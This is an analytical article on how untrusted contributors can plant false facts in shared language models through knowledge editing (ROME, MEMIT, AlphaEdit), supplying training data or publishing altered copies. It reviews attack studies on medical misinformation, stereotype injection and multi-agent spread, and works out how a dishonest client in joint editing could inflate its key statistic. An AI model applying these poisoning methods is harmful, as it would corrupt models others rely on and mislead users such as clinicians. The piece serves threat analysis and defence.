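# False facts planted in shared language models by untrusted contributors

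## How a fact in a language model is edited, and who can edit it

A language model is a program that continues text. It works out each next piece of a word using its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. Most current models have billions of them. Any fact a model can recall without looking it up, such as the capital of Namibia, is stored somewhere in the weights, but there is no single entry for Namibia that someone could correct. Knowledge editing techniques instead make a targeted change that gives the model a new answer about one fact without full retraining. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) defined the task and proposed measures for it. In one of the paper's examples, a small question-answering model names "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia, and an edit changes the answer to Windhoek.

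Editing becomes a security question when the model is shared, meaning that several parties can change its weights or instructions and other people rely on its answers. A contributor is anyone who can make such a change, directly or indirectly, and is untrusted if the others cannot vouch for their honesty. Whether an untrusted contributor could plant a false fact, or damage the model, for everybody else depends on what an edit does to the weights and who can make one.

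### Facts as keys and values

Research on model editing represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example (Michael Jordan, plays the sport, basketball). An edit request states a change in readable form, such as replacing basketball with baseball as Jordan's sport. A weight update is the block of numbers added to the model's weights to carry out the request. A reviewer can check an edit request against an encyclopedia, but nobody can check a weight update that way just by looking at it.

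Where do the numbers go? Nearly all language models are transformers, stacks of layers in which an attention part moves information between positions in the text and a feed-forward part then processes each position separately. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) put forward the view that the feed-forward part works like a memory: its first half responds to a pattern in the input (the key), and its second half returns content that goes with that pattern (the value). Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, simplified this by treating the second weight matrix, W, as one large store with the rule

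$$v = Wk$$

Here k is a vector (a list of numbers) that represents the subject, and v is the vector that represents the information the layer retrieves about it. *MuEdit* (2026), an editing method, still relies on this account, and the rule also applies to the gated feed-forward layers of newer models.

The evidence for this came from an experiment on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues ran 1,000 factual statements through the model three times each: once normally, once with noise added over the subject's name, and once with the noise but with one internal state restored to its clean value. The noise lowered the probability of the correct object by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state in a middle layer, at the last piece of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward parts accounted for most of the effect there, and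 attention for little.

Researchers still dispute how far this supports the view that models store facts in particular places. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that such tracing does not identify the best layer to edit, and *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) calls the local storage of facts an unverified assumption. But *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) counts the probing and editing studies as strong evidence that feed-forward layers are one place where models store facts. The dispute matters little to someone who wants to plant a falsehood, since the update only has to change the model's answer.

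### The arithmetic of an edit

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method that Meng, Bau and colleagues built on this picture, changes one fact in one layer. It needs two vectors. The key k comes from running the model on short texts that end with the subject's name and averaging what reaches W at the last piece of the name. For the target value v\*, an optimiser searches for a vector that makes the model answer with the new object when it replaces the layer's output, while a penalty keeps the model's general description of the subject close to what it was. The weight update then follows from a formula. In the notation of Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, lightly simplified, it is

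$$\Delta W_{\text{ROME}} = \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^{\top} C^{-1}}{k^{\top} C^{-1} k}$$

W is the matrix before the edit, so Wk is the layer's current output for the subject, and v\* − Wk is the gap between that output and the target. The symbol ⊤ turns a column into a row. C summarises the keys the layer already uses. It equals K₀K₀⊤, where the columns of K₀ are those keys, and researchers estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia text. Its inverse, C⁻¹, steers the change away from directions that existing keys use heavily. The denominator is a single number that scales the update so that the new matrix sends k exactly to v\*.

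Two dimensions are enough to see it work. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged, and let k = (1,0) and v\* = (0,1). The gap is (0,1) − (1,0) = (−1,1), the denominator is 1, and so

$$W + \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The edited matrix maps (1,0) to (0,1), as requested, and still maps (0,1) to itself. But it changes the output for a key between the two, such as (0.6, 0.8), which the original matrix returned unchanged and the edited one maps to (0, 1.4). The more another subject's key overlaps with k, the more the edit changes that key's output. This fits the remark by Meng and colleagues that spillover is most likely on neighbouring subjects.

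MEMIT, the method of Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, handles many facts at once:

$$\Delta W_{\text{MEMIT}} = R K^{\top} (C + K K^{\top})^{-1}$$

The columns of K are the keys of all the new facts. Each column of R is the target value for one of those facts minus what W returns for its key. C summarises the existing keys, as before, and KK⊤ summarises the new ones in the same way. ROME fits its new fact exactly, whereas MEMIT minimises the total squared error over old and new facts together, so it fits each fact only approximately. On the toy example it would move (1,0) only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5). In a real model the editor chooses how much weight to give the old facts, and MEMIT spreads the change over several successive layers.

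Other ways of changing an answer differ from these mainly in how they affect the model's other answers. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a projection that removes from the update any component that would act on a sample of keys the editor wants to preserve. Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on examples of the new fact and has no such formula to protect neighbouring facts. A third group of methods leaves the original weights unchanged and supplies the new fact from an external memory or in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reviews these methods alongside those that change the weights.

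A change is relevant to shared models only if it reaches other people. For example, a false statement in a prompt can affect every user if an operator puts it in the standing instructions of a public chatbot, but it affects no one else if a user types it in a private conversation.

### Three measures of an edit

Suppose f(x) is the original model's answer to a question x, and f′(x) is the edited model's answer. Edit success is the share of edited facts for which f′(x) is the new answer. Portability is the share of reworded or related questions for which f′(x) is the new answer or follows from it. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates portability with an edit to the name of the US president, after which the model should also give the correct party for the president. Locality is the share of unrelated questions for which f′(x) = f(x).

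The names and exact tests vary between papers. Yao and colleagues, who introduced portability, score plain rewordings separately under "generalization", and many papers call locality "specificity". *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same three measures to malicious edits.

On GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new object more probable than the old one for practically all of 7,500 test facts and for 96.4% of the reworded prompts. This is a looser test than checking whether the model outputs the new object. On questions about neighbouring subjects, the right answer was still more probable than the new object in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Plain fine-tuning on the larger GPT-J also reached 100% success on the test facts, but the right answer stayed more probable in only 10.3% of the neighbouring cases, because the model had learned to favour the new answer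 almost everywhere.

Edits to weights often lack portability, meaning that they don't carry over to related questions. After Yao and colleagues edited GPT-J with ROME, its answers reflected the edit 37% of the time when the question used another name for the subject, and 51% of the time when it required one further step of reasoning. Edits also work in only one direction. A model edited to give a new answer to "Who is the CEO of Apple?" needs a second edit to connect that person's name back to Apple.

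In the ROME experiments, a locality test that drew its unrelated questions at random from a wide range of facts detected little of the damage that questions about neighbouring subjects revealed. Someone who checks a suspect model with a general quiz may therefore miss a malicious edit.

### Who can change a shared model

A contributor may hold one or more of five rights.

| Right | What the contributor controls | How the change reaches others |
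|---|---|---|
| Sending weight updates | Numbers that go straight into the model | A server combines the updates of several clients into one model |
| Sending training data | Text or worked examples | Someone else's training run turns them into weights |
| Rating answers | Votes for or against the model's output | The operator trains the model towards answers with good ratings |
| Publishing a copy | A complete set of weights | Other people download the copy and build on it |
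| Changing a live service | The weights or standing instructions of a running system | Users get the change with their next question |

Some rights allow much more precise edits than others. A contributor who can send weights, publish a copy or replace the weights of a service can run ROME or MEMIT privately and hand over the result. *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a time of under three minutes for editing ten facts with MEMIT in a model of seven billion weights. Contributors who supply only data or ratings must rely on somebody else's training process to make the change, and they have less control over which neighbouring facts change with it.

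Ways of editing a model also differ in what the receiving side can see. In joint editing, several institutions merge their edits into one model. In *CollabEdit* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), each client sends weight updates instead of edit requests, because the requests may contain private information. The server therefore cannot read the requests or check whether they are true. The design assumes a "trustworthy and non-adversarial" setting, which does not hold when a contributor is untrusted.

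A model hub is a public site, such as Hugging Face, where people upload, change and download models. Youssef and colleagues point out that hubs let anyone re-upload an altered model without checking that it was trained the way its publisher says. The PoisonGPT demonstration used this gap. Such a copy lacks provenance, a checkable record of who made it, from what and with which changes. Proprietary models avoid this route, but Youssef and colleagues see no guarantee that employees with access to the weights won't alter them.

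### False facts, honest mistakes and broken models

Developers of editing methods warned of misuse from the start. De Cao and colleagues wrote in 2021 that "malicious agents" might use their technique to inject incorrect knowledge, and the 2022 papers on ROME and MEMIT give similar warnings. CounterFact, the test set of 21,919 records released with ROME, measures how well a method inserts false statements, which are a harder test because the model initially gives them low probability. The standard scores for editing therefore largely measure how well a method can plant falsehoods.

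The formulas work the same way whether v\* encodes a truth or a falsehood, so a hospital that enters an outdated guideline in good faith produces the same kind of update as a saboteur who enters a dangerous one. Honest contributors can also contradict each other. Zheng and colleagues define a knowledge conflict as two edit requests that change the same subject and relation to different objects, but the conflict alone is not enough to tell which side is wrong or lying. A mistaken contributor has no reason to hide the edit and will usually withdraw it once someone points out the error, while a malicious one can choose the fact and the timing to avoid scrutiny.

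Planting one fact works best with few edits and high locality, whereas degrading the whole model may need only a large number of edits. Youssef and colleagues also cite cases in which a single ROME edit made a model collapse, a fault that later versions of the method avoid. MEMIT inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J in one batch with 98.9% success, but the neighbourhood score fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. Edits made one after another, as in a model that many parties keep updating, do far more harm. *Knowledge Updating?* reports success rates close to zero for both ROME and MEMIT under sequential editing, and Fang and colleagues describe how the distortions accumulate until the model forgets facts and can no longer write coherent sentences.

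AlphaEdit postpones this decline but does not prevent it. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, found that results were stable up to 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000. Large-scale editing also hurt the model's performance on general tasks and its refusal of unsafe requests. Even at 2,000 edits, the neighbourhood score of Llama3-8B had dropped from 89% to 69%, because the projection protects only the keys sampled to build it. Researchers following a published procedure made all of these edits, so an operator whose shared model gets worse after thousands of contributions cannot conclude from the decline alone that anyone meant harm.

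## How far one planted fact reaches: EditRisk-Bench and related experiments

The harm from a single planted fact depends on how many questions it affects. The model may repeat the fact only when a user asks about it directly, or the fact may also influence the model's advice, its calculations and even the answers of other models.

The broadest set of measurements comes from EditRisk-Bench, which Mao and colleagues published in May 2026. They assume an attacker who can edit a model but can't fully retrain it or see its original training data. Their 6,863 test items come from older datasets. Of the items, 1,068 plant a single false statement, 3,000 test chains of reasoning that rest on false facts, and 1,868 test chains that rest on real changes in the world. Another 127 plant social stereotypes, and 800 are meant to make the model behave unsafely or unethically.

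The main tests applied five editing methods to three open models with seven or eight billion weights each. ROME and MEMIT are described above. Knowledge Neurons adjusts individual units that it associates with a fact. IKE puts the false fact in the prompt with worked examples. WISE stores it in an added memory, which the model uses when a question seems related. The table gives the results for Llama3-8B, in percent.

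| Method | Where the false fact goes | Edit success | Portability | Locality | Chained questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 22 | 22 | – | 13–16 |
| Knowledge Neurons | Weights | 21 | 21 | 96 | 17 |
| ROME | Weights | 99 | 58 | 42 | 21 |
| MEMIT | Weights | 72 | 39 | 37 | 16 |
| IKE | Prompt | 60 | 52 | 64 | 30 |
| WISE | Added memory | 100 | 99 | 100 | 48 |

ROME planted nearly every fact. The score of 22% before editing is high for false answers, probably because the scoring gives partial credit when some of the words match. The false answer failed to appear about two times in five on related questions, and ROME also changed more than half of the answers it should have left alone. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B responded similarly to ROME. Knowledge Neurons failed to plant the facts, and its locality was high only because the edit hardly changed the model.

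Answering a chained question requires combining two to four facts. For example, if an edit makes Michael Jordan a cricketer, the model should answer "England" when asked which country his sport began in. Editing with ROME raised the share of chained questions answered consistently with the edit from 16% to only 21%, even though a correct answer to any one of several paraphrases was enough. The edited model recalled all the planted facts when asked directly, and it answered 59% of the separate steps correctly. A user who asks a chained question will therefore usually not get the answer that follows from the planted fact, and may notice that the model contradicts itself.

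Edits that mimic real changes in the world did better on chained questions than other edits. After an edit with ROME, Llama3-8B answered 46% of the chained questions about such changes in line with the edit. Mao and colleagues infer that plausible falsehoods are easier to plant. But 76% of these questions need only two steps, compared with 38% of the others, and the comparison includes no scores from before the edits, so part of the gap may just come from these questions being easier.

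### Why general tests stay flat

Mao and colleagues also ran four general tests on Llama3-8B before and after planting misinformation with ROME, averaging over five edits. Scores fell from 62.2% to 61.1% on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), from 33.0% to 31.9% on NaturalQuestions (general knowledge), and from 85.2% to 83.9% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The score on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) stayed at 99.6%, which is surprisingly high for a model of this size.

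The corresponding figures for stereotype edits add no independent evidence, because their averages and error margins match those in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) to the second decimal.

These scores can hold steady even when locality is only 42%, because the locality questions that accompany each edit tend to ask about the same subject or its neighbours, where an edit does most of its damage. The general tests cover thousands of subjects. Suppose an edit garbles every answer about 30 neighbouring subjects, and a test of 3,000 questions includes three about them. The score then falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. Mathematics problems hardly depend on recalled facts. Locality also counts every changed answer, including when one wrong answer replaces another, which doesn't affect an accuracy score.

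Mao and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise edits. It did better than such tests but generalised poorly to editing methods it was not trained on.

### What the in-context results mean for other users

The strongest results in EditRisk-Bench come from methods the paper classes as "in-context", which do not change the model's original weights. Mao and colleagues conclude that these methods are more effective attacks than methods that change the weights. On Llama3-8B, this holds only for WISE, because IKE trailed ROME in both edit success and portability.

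WISE is also hard to classify. Youssef and colleagues class it as memory-based because it stores new facts in a cache. The distinction matters for a shared model because a publisher could distribute such a memory with the weights. Anyone who compared the copy with the original would probably notice the extra component.

All the results for closed models come from in-context methods. The paper classes DeepSeek-R1 as closed, although its weights are public. With IKE, GPT-4 repeated 93% of the planted facts but gave answers consistent with them on only 29% of chained questions. PokeMQA, which splits a question into steps and checks each step against a store of edited facts, raised that 29% to 69%. With 3,000 edits in the store instead of one, the rate fell to 46%.

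These scores largely reflect a capable model using the information it has been given, as operators normally want it to, though Mao and colleagues take them as evidence that advanced models are vulnerable. The results matter to other users of GPT-4 only if an attacker can write to something that the service adds to everybody's prompt, such as its standing instructions or a shared document store. The rows for ROME and MEMIT are the relevant ones for contributors who send or publish weights.

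Even when shared instructions contain a false fact, the model might not present it as its own knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, gave Qwen3-8B invented facts in a labelled part of the prompt. When the model went along with a fact, it almost always mentioned its source. On simple questions, only 9% of its answers used the fact without mentioning the source. Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model on documents about 10,000 invented facts, each document preceded by its fact under the same label. That figure rose to 86%, even for facts that were not in the training set. Anyone who adopted a model trained this way would be much more exposed to whoever writes its standing instructions.

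### Three attack studies from 2024

Chen and colleagues tested editing as an attack two years before EditRisk-Bench appeared. They planted false claims about common knowledge, such as "Vaccines contain microchips", and specialist claims in medicine and the natural sciences, such as "Osteoblasts impede myelination", in five models with seven or eight billion weights. When they used ROME to edit Llama3-8B, the share of direct questions that got the false answer rose from 1% to 90% for common knowledge and from 2% to 52% for specialist claims.

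Chen and colleagues concluded that falsehoods about common knowledge are easier to plant than specialist ones. Their results are more mixed, since ROME planted specialist claims more often than common ones in two of the five models, Alpaca and Vicuna. The two kinds of claim differed more consistently in portability, which the researchers tested with questions that use another name for the subject, such as "immunizations" for vaccines. Across the five models, ROME's portability was 23% to 72% for common knowledge and 6% to 29% for specialist claims.

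They also planted single stereotypes, for example that the student who does badly in mathematics is female. After the ROME edits, Llama3-8B gave the planted answer to 92% of the gender questions, up from 44%, and to all of the race questions, up from 15%. Planting one gender stereotype also made the model's answers to questions about race, religion and sexual orientation more biased. Putting the same sentence in the prompt did this much less. Scores on BoolQ and the other general tests changed by little more than a percentage point. Edits that corrected errors lowered the BoolQ score more than the malicious edits did, so these scores can't be used to distinguish an honest contributor from a hostile one.

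A planted fact can spread in conversation to models that nobody has edited. In *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot to back its claims with detailed evidence, planted a false fact in it with ROME, and put it in a group conversation with four unedited chatbots. After three rounds, the unedited chatbots gave the false answer for 38% of 1,000 test facts when all five ran on Llama 3 8B, 42% with Vicuna and 51% with Gemma. Without the training in persuasion, the figure for Vicuna fell to 23%, but the other two hardly changed. Offensive falsehoods spread less, at rates between 15% and 18%. In a group of ten Vicuna chatbots, the rate for ordinary falsehoods was 29%.

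The other participants' weights never changed. They picked up the falsehood from the conversation, and it lasted beyond the chat only if they saved the transcript and searched it later, in which case they still gave the false answer for 27% to 51% of the facts. A control test helps to explain these numbers. An unedited Llama 3 that only read the false answer in its prompt repeated it 76% of the time, and 91% of the time when the prompt included made-up evidence. The set-up also favoured the attacker, because the platform told the group to discuss the planted fact, a subject that might never come up in ordinary use.

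Ju and colleagues report that editing left scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, practically unchanged. But the exam could hardly have detected any damage to Gemma, which scored 13.7% before any edit, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

In the third study, *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) considered hospitals that download an open model, adapt it and upload it again for others. They tested 1,025 false biomedical facts, changing about 1.1% of the model's weights, all in one layer. One false fact was that insulin treats low blood sugar instead of high blood sugar. The edits made the false statements much more probable, both in the original wording and in paraphrases. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, stayed the same.

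Han and colleagues also edited Llama-3 8B with false statements linked to questions from the US medical licensing exam, and 36% of its answers changed. This figure includes every answer that differed from the original model's, so it can't be used to work out how many of the new answers were the ones the attacker wanted, or how many of the old ones had been right.

### How deep an edit goes

An edit to GPT-J planted the false fact that nitroprusside, a blood-pressure drug, treats high blood sugar. The model then repeated the error when asked about the drug in different contexts. Han and colleagues took such results to mean that the model had thoroughly absorbed the false fact, but later work casts doubt on this interpretation.

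Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, studied what ROME and MEMIT edits do inside a model. In one example, the edit replaces radium with krypton as the element that Marie Curie discovered. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the edited layer's push towards the answer about 35 times as strong as normal. Attention in the later layers then concentrated on this signal, while the later feed-forward parts worked much as before. Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edit suppresses the old fact without overwriting it. In support, they found a single set of positions in the edited weights and tested it on edits they had not used to find it. Removing those positions made the original answer more probable than the planted one again in 68% to 82% of these edits.

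This would explain why planted facts work so poorly in multi-step reasoning. The edit overpowers one answer but leaves intact the knowledge the model uses to work out others. The pattern is clearest in GPT-2 XL, an old and small model. In LLaMA-3.2, the edited layer's signal grew only modestly, and the surge in attention came several layers later. Holmov and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply the much larger Llama 3.3 70B believes planted facts. They compared model editing with persuasive standing instructions and with training on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and textbook passages that take the false fact for granted. They count a model as believing a fact if it uses the fact in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged and represents it internally as it does true statements.

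One of the 24 falsehoods the researchers planted was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see whether the model would apply it, they asked for smart oven software, safety rules for a bakery and an estimate of the bakery's maintenance costs. They then told the model that it had been trained on something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that repeated the false claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

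AlphaEdit did badly throughout, often planting one aspect or consequence of the story without the rest. Standing instructions shaped the model's work on related tasks, but the model tended to drop the falsehood when challenged. After training on documents, the model applied the falsehood in related tasks and kept to it when challenged, except for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. More time to reason did not help Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model trained in the same way, find the error. Classifiers that read a smaller model's internal states could not distinguish the most plausible planted facts from true ones.

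The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which works on one subject and one object at a time. To use it, Slocum and colleagues had to split descriptions several paragraphs long into single-sentence edits. Even so, a saboteur who wants a falsehood to survive scrutiny faces the same difficulty, because false claims about the world have implications that a single edit does not cover.

Quick edits, then, are mostly shallow, and planting a falsehood that holds up takes a training run. Contributors who supply training data or publish a complete copy of a model are therefore more dangerous than the speed of ROME would suggest. Training on documents also has side effects. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained intensively on a single false fact became worse at telling real entities from invented ones, while their scores on three general tests stayed within the margin of error. Testing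 whether a model can tell real rivers and minerals from invented ones might therefore reveal tampering that a mathematics test misses.

### Two objections

Some edits damage a model so much that users may notice and stop relying on it, which would limit these attacks, but others barely change its perplexity. In the experiments of Holmov and colleagues, single ROME edits raised the perplexity of GPT-2 XL from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and in extreme cases to more than one million, which makes a model useless. Perplexity rose much less in Qwen2.5, from 7.4 to 8.1, and in LLaMA-3.2, from 9.5 to 9.6. MEMIT planted 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL at once and left its perplexity almost unchanged.

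As Youssef and colleagues reply, minor changes to the methods prevent such collapses. An attacker can also test each edited copy in private and discard any that break. The objection is stronger for long series of edits, since even AlphaEdit deteriorates after a few thousand. That limits how many falsehoods someone can plant one after another without being noticed, but it doesn't protect against a contributor who wants the model to collapse.

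The other objection is that language models make mistakes anyway, so a planted one adds little. Han and colleagues grant that well-informed users know this and may check what they read, but add that clinicians often lack the time, and that users can hardly trace where an error came in when a model works through many steps on its own. The results of Chen and colleagues also weaken the objection, because Llama3-8B hardly ever gave the chosen false answers about common knowledge before the edit. A drug company could also choose a falsehood that sells its product, whereas ordinary mistakes favour no one in particular.

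The objection is stronger where a model was already unreliable. Alpaca already gave the stereotyped answer to 76% of the gender questions, and ROME raised this to 96%. Small models rarely answer specialist questions correctly, so an edit often just replaces one wrong answer with another, although the attacker chooses the new answer and most people who ask will get it.

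## Merging edits from several institutions: CollabEdit and FedAlphaEdit

In the experiments described so far, one editor worked alone on one model. In joint editing, several institutions contribute edits, such as hospitals correcting clinical facts or banks entering new regulations, but the law or their own rules forbid them to show each other their edit requests. Each institution edits its own copy of the model, and a server sends everyone the merged result, so a false edit by one hospital reaches the doctors at all the others.

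CollabEdit, by Zheng and colleagues, merges edits made with MEMIT, and FedAlphaEdit (Sugawara and Okada, 2026) adapts the method to AlphaEdit. In both systems, each client sends its weight update together with a matrix that summarises the keys of the facts it has edited. In CollabEdit this matrix is KᵢKᵢ⊤, where the columns of Kᵢ are client i's keys. It shows which directions the keys occupy and how heavily, but not what the new answers are.

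### How the CollabEdit merge works

If a server averages the updates from ten clients that have edited different facts, each edit keeps only a tenth of its strength. Adding the updates keeps the edits at full strength, but each client computed its update without accounting for the others' edits, so the sum overshoots wherever the clients' keys overlap. Zheng and colleagues instead aim for the update that MEMIT would produce if all the edit requests were in one place.

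By the MEMIT formula, client i sends

$$\Delta_i = R_i K_i^{\top}(C + K_i K_i^{\top})^{-1}$$

C, the summary of existing keys, is the same for everyone, while Rᵢ holds the client's own gaps between target and current outputs. If one editor had all the requests, K and R would consist of the clients' matrices placed side by side. The products KK⊤ and RK⊤ are then just the sums of the clients' own products, and the joint update is

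$$\Delta_{\text{all}} = \Big(\sum_i R_i K_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(C + \sum_j K_j K_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

The server does not receive RᵢKᵢ⊤. It can work it out, though, because multiplying Δᵢ by C + KᵢKᵢ⊤ cancels the inverse in the client's formula. Substituting this gives the CollabEdit merge:

$$\Delta_{\text{all}} = \sum_i \Delta_i\,(C + K_i K_i^{\top})\Big(C + \sum_j K_j K_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

The server has every term on the right-hand side. The equality is exact for a single layer if all clients start from the same model.

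Zheng and colleagues tested CollabEdit's merge on GPT-2 XL with ten clients and 500 edits each. Afterwards the new object was more probable than the old one for 89.7% of the facts, the same share as when they made all 5,000 edits in one place. Simple averaging reached 33.1%, which overstates its effect because the new object was already more probable in 21.5% of cases before any edit. Task Arithmetic, which adds the updates and scales the sum, reached 61.7%. On neighbouring subjects, averaging scored 77% and CollabEdit 65%, compared with 78% before any edit, but averaging did better only because it had changed the model so little.

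### Adapting the merge to AlphaEdit

AlphaEdit plants facts more reliably than MEMIT, so using it in CollabEdit looks like an easy improvement. Sugawara and Okada found that the combination fails, for a reason that is visible in the formulas. An AlphaEdit update has the form

$$\Delta_i = R_i K_i^{\top}P\,(K_i K_i^{\top}P + \beta I)^{-1}$$

P is AlphaEdit's projection, which shields the protected keys, I is the identity matrix, and β is a constant that replaces C. The CollabEdit multiplier cancels the inverse in MEMIT's formula but not this one, so the merge distorts the edits.

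The multiplier also undoes the projection. Suppose (1,0) is a protected key, and a client's update is the single row (0,1), which responds only to the second coordinate. Multiplying this row by a matrix that mixes the coordinates, such as

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.2\\0.2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

turns it into (0.2, 1), which responds to the protected key as well. Every client has respected the protected facts, and the merged model still changes them.

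FedAlphaEdit matches the multiplier to the editing method. Clients send PKᵢKᵢ⊤P as their key statistic, and the server computes

$$\Delta_{\text{all}} = \Big[\sum_i \Delta_i\,(P K_i K_i^{\top}P + \beta I)\Big]\Big(\sum_j P K_j K_j^{\top}P + \beta I\Big)^{-1}$$

Now the terms cancel again, and the result equals AlphaEdit applied to all the requests at once. The table gives results in percent for GPT-2 XL, again with ten clients and 500 edits each. The last column shows how much of the merged update lies outside the directions AlphaEdit permits.

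| Method | Edit success | Neighbouring answers kept | Update outside permitted directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit in one place | 97.1 | 64.4 | about 0 |
| AlphaEdit with the CollabEdit merge | 79.7 | 60.2 | 14 |
| AlphaEdit with simple averaging | 31.2 | 77.2 | about 0 |
| FedAlphaEdit | 94.7 | 66.4 | about 0 |
| CollabEdit with MEMIT | 90.8 | 64.3 | 26.5 |

The mismatched merge does worse as the number of clients grows. When Sugawara and Okada divided the same 5,000 edits between two clients, edit success was 93.8%, and with five clients it was 87.3%. FedAlphaEdit falls 2.4 points short of making all the edits in one place because the edits span several layers. Changes to the lower layers shift the keys in the higher ones, and each client sees only the shifts that its own edits cause. When the researchers edited a single layer, the gap shrank to 0.1 points or less. They worked with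 two models of 1.5 billion weights, so results for larger models could differ.

In a third design, *FLEKE* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), clients share vectors instead of finished updates. The published version calls the task FedLEKE. Each client uploads the key and target vector of each edited fact to a server. At set times, it downloads the vectors that resemble its own and uses them to edit its model again. With eight clients and about 10,000 edits to GPT-J, this reached 99.2% of the overall score of MEMIT run in one place, while averaging reached 73.3%.

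In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a client had changed the citizenship of the artist Josef Albers to Canada. A second client had tried to change Ulrica Arfvidsson's citizenship to Kenya, but its model answered "Italy". The model gave the intended answer only after the second client used the first client's vector for Albers. The borrowed vector helped in this case, but it changed an answer about someone the first client had never edited. Zhao and colleagues did not test what a vector from a hostile client would do.

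### What one dishonest client could do

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment with a hostile client in joint editing, so the effect of a dishonest client must be inferred from the formulas and from tests with honest clients. CollabEdit assumes honest clients. Sugawara and Okada assume that the server follows the rules even if its operator would like to read the data, and they define no formal threat model (a statement of what an attacker wants and can do). More has been published on attacks against ordinary joint training. *FedLNS* (2026), for example, compares ways of combining updates when up to 40% of the clients are malicious.

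The edits in the GPT-2 XL experiments came from a version of CounterFact, the test set of false statements, so all ten clients were in effect planting falsehoods. About nine in ten of these falsehoods ended up in the merged model. The case of one dishonest client among honest ones remains untested.

A small example suggests that a client planting a false fact would do just as well. Let C be the identity matrix, and let each of ten clients edit one fact, with orthogonal keys of length 1. MEMIT then moves each client's output halfway to its target, as in the earlier toy example. In the direction of a client's own key, C + KᵢKᵢ⊤ multiplies by 2 and the inverse of the total divides by 2. The CollabEdit multiplier is therefore 1, so a false edit passes into the shared model at full strength, whereas averaging over the ten clients would cut it to a tenth.

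Averaging would cut the nine honest edits to a tenth of their size along with the false one, so weakening the false edit is not a reason to use it. A dishonest contributor could also offset the averaging by sending an update ten times as large, though the server might notice the size.

Robust averaging, the usual defence in joint training, is also a poor fit for joint editing. It discards or outweighs contributions that differ from the majority, but honest clients are supposed to differ, because each knows something the others don't. In the toy example, if the keys are the coordinate axes, only one client contributes to any given column of the merged matrix. The median of one number and nine zeros is zero, so taking the median would delete every edit, true or false.

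An attacker may also need to control fewer clients than in joint training. According to earlier work cited in *XFED* (2026), an attacker typically has to control around 20% of the clients for an attack on joint training to succeed, which is hard when the clients are hospitals or companies with their own security. In the toy example, one client out of ten plants its fact without help, and one out of a thousand would be able to do the same.

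### Lying about the key statistic

When clients edit the same fact, the key statistics decide how much each of them counts. Keep C as the identity, and let two clients edit the same key k, one truthfully and one falsely. If both report honest statistics, each update gets the multiplier

$$\frac{1+1}{1+1+1} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Now suppose the liar sends the same update as before but overstates its statistic ninefold. The multipliers become

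$$\text{liar: } \frac{1+9}{1+9+1} = \frac{10}{11} \qquad\qquad \text{honest client: } \frac{1+1}{1+9+1} = \frac{2}{11}$$

The dishonest client now has five times the influence of the honest one, even though its update looks normal. The server must therefore check the statistics as well as the updates.

One possible check is whether a client's update matches its statistic. An honest update, multiplied by C + KᵢKᵢ⊤, can only contain directions that also occur in the client's keys. But an overstated statistic passes this test because only its size is wrong, not its direction. A dishonest client could also make the sizes agree by entering the same false request nine times. The update and the statistic would then both be correct for those nine requests, and the output would move 9/11 of the way to the false target and 1/11 of the way to the true one. The repetition would be obvious in a list of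 edit requests, but the CollabEdit server has no such list.

A client can also do damage without planting a false fact. In the toy example, if it sends an empty update with a statistic of 18 times the identity matrix, the multiplier for every honest client falls from 1 to 2/20, so their corrections are applied at a tenth of their strength. The merged model would have hardly learned anything, which would look much like a technical fault to the other institutions.

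How much of this carries over to a real model depends on C, which is far from the identity. Zheng and colleagues measured the overall size of the key statistic for 100 edits and found it was about 0.0001% of the size of C. At that ratio, overstating a few edits ninefold would barely change the multipliers, so a liar would have to exaggerate much more. But overall size is a crude guide because it mostly reflects the directions that existing keys use most, while an edit depends on how heavily those keys use the direction of its own key. In FedAlphaEdit, β takes the place of C, and Sugawara and Okada set it to 10. Exaggeration might matter more there, but nobody has measured it.

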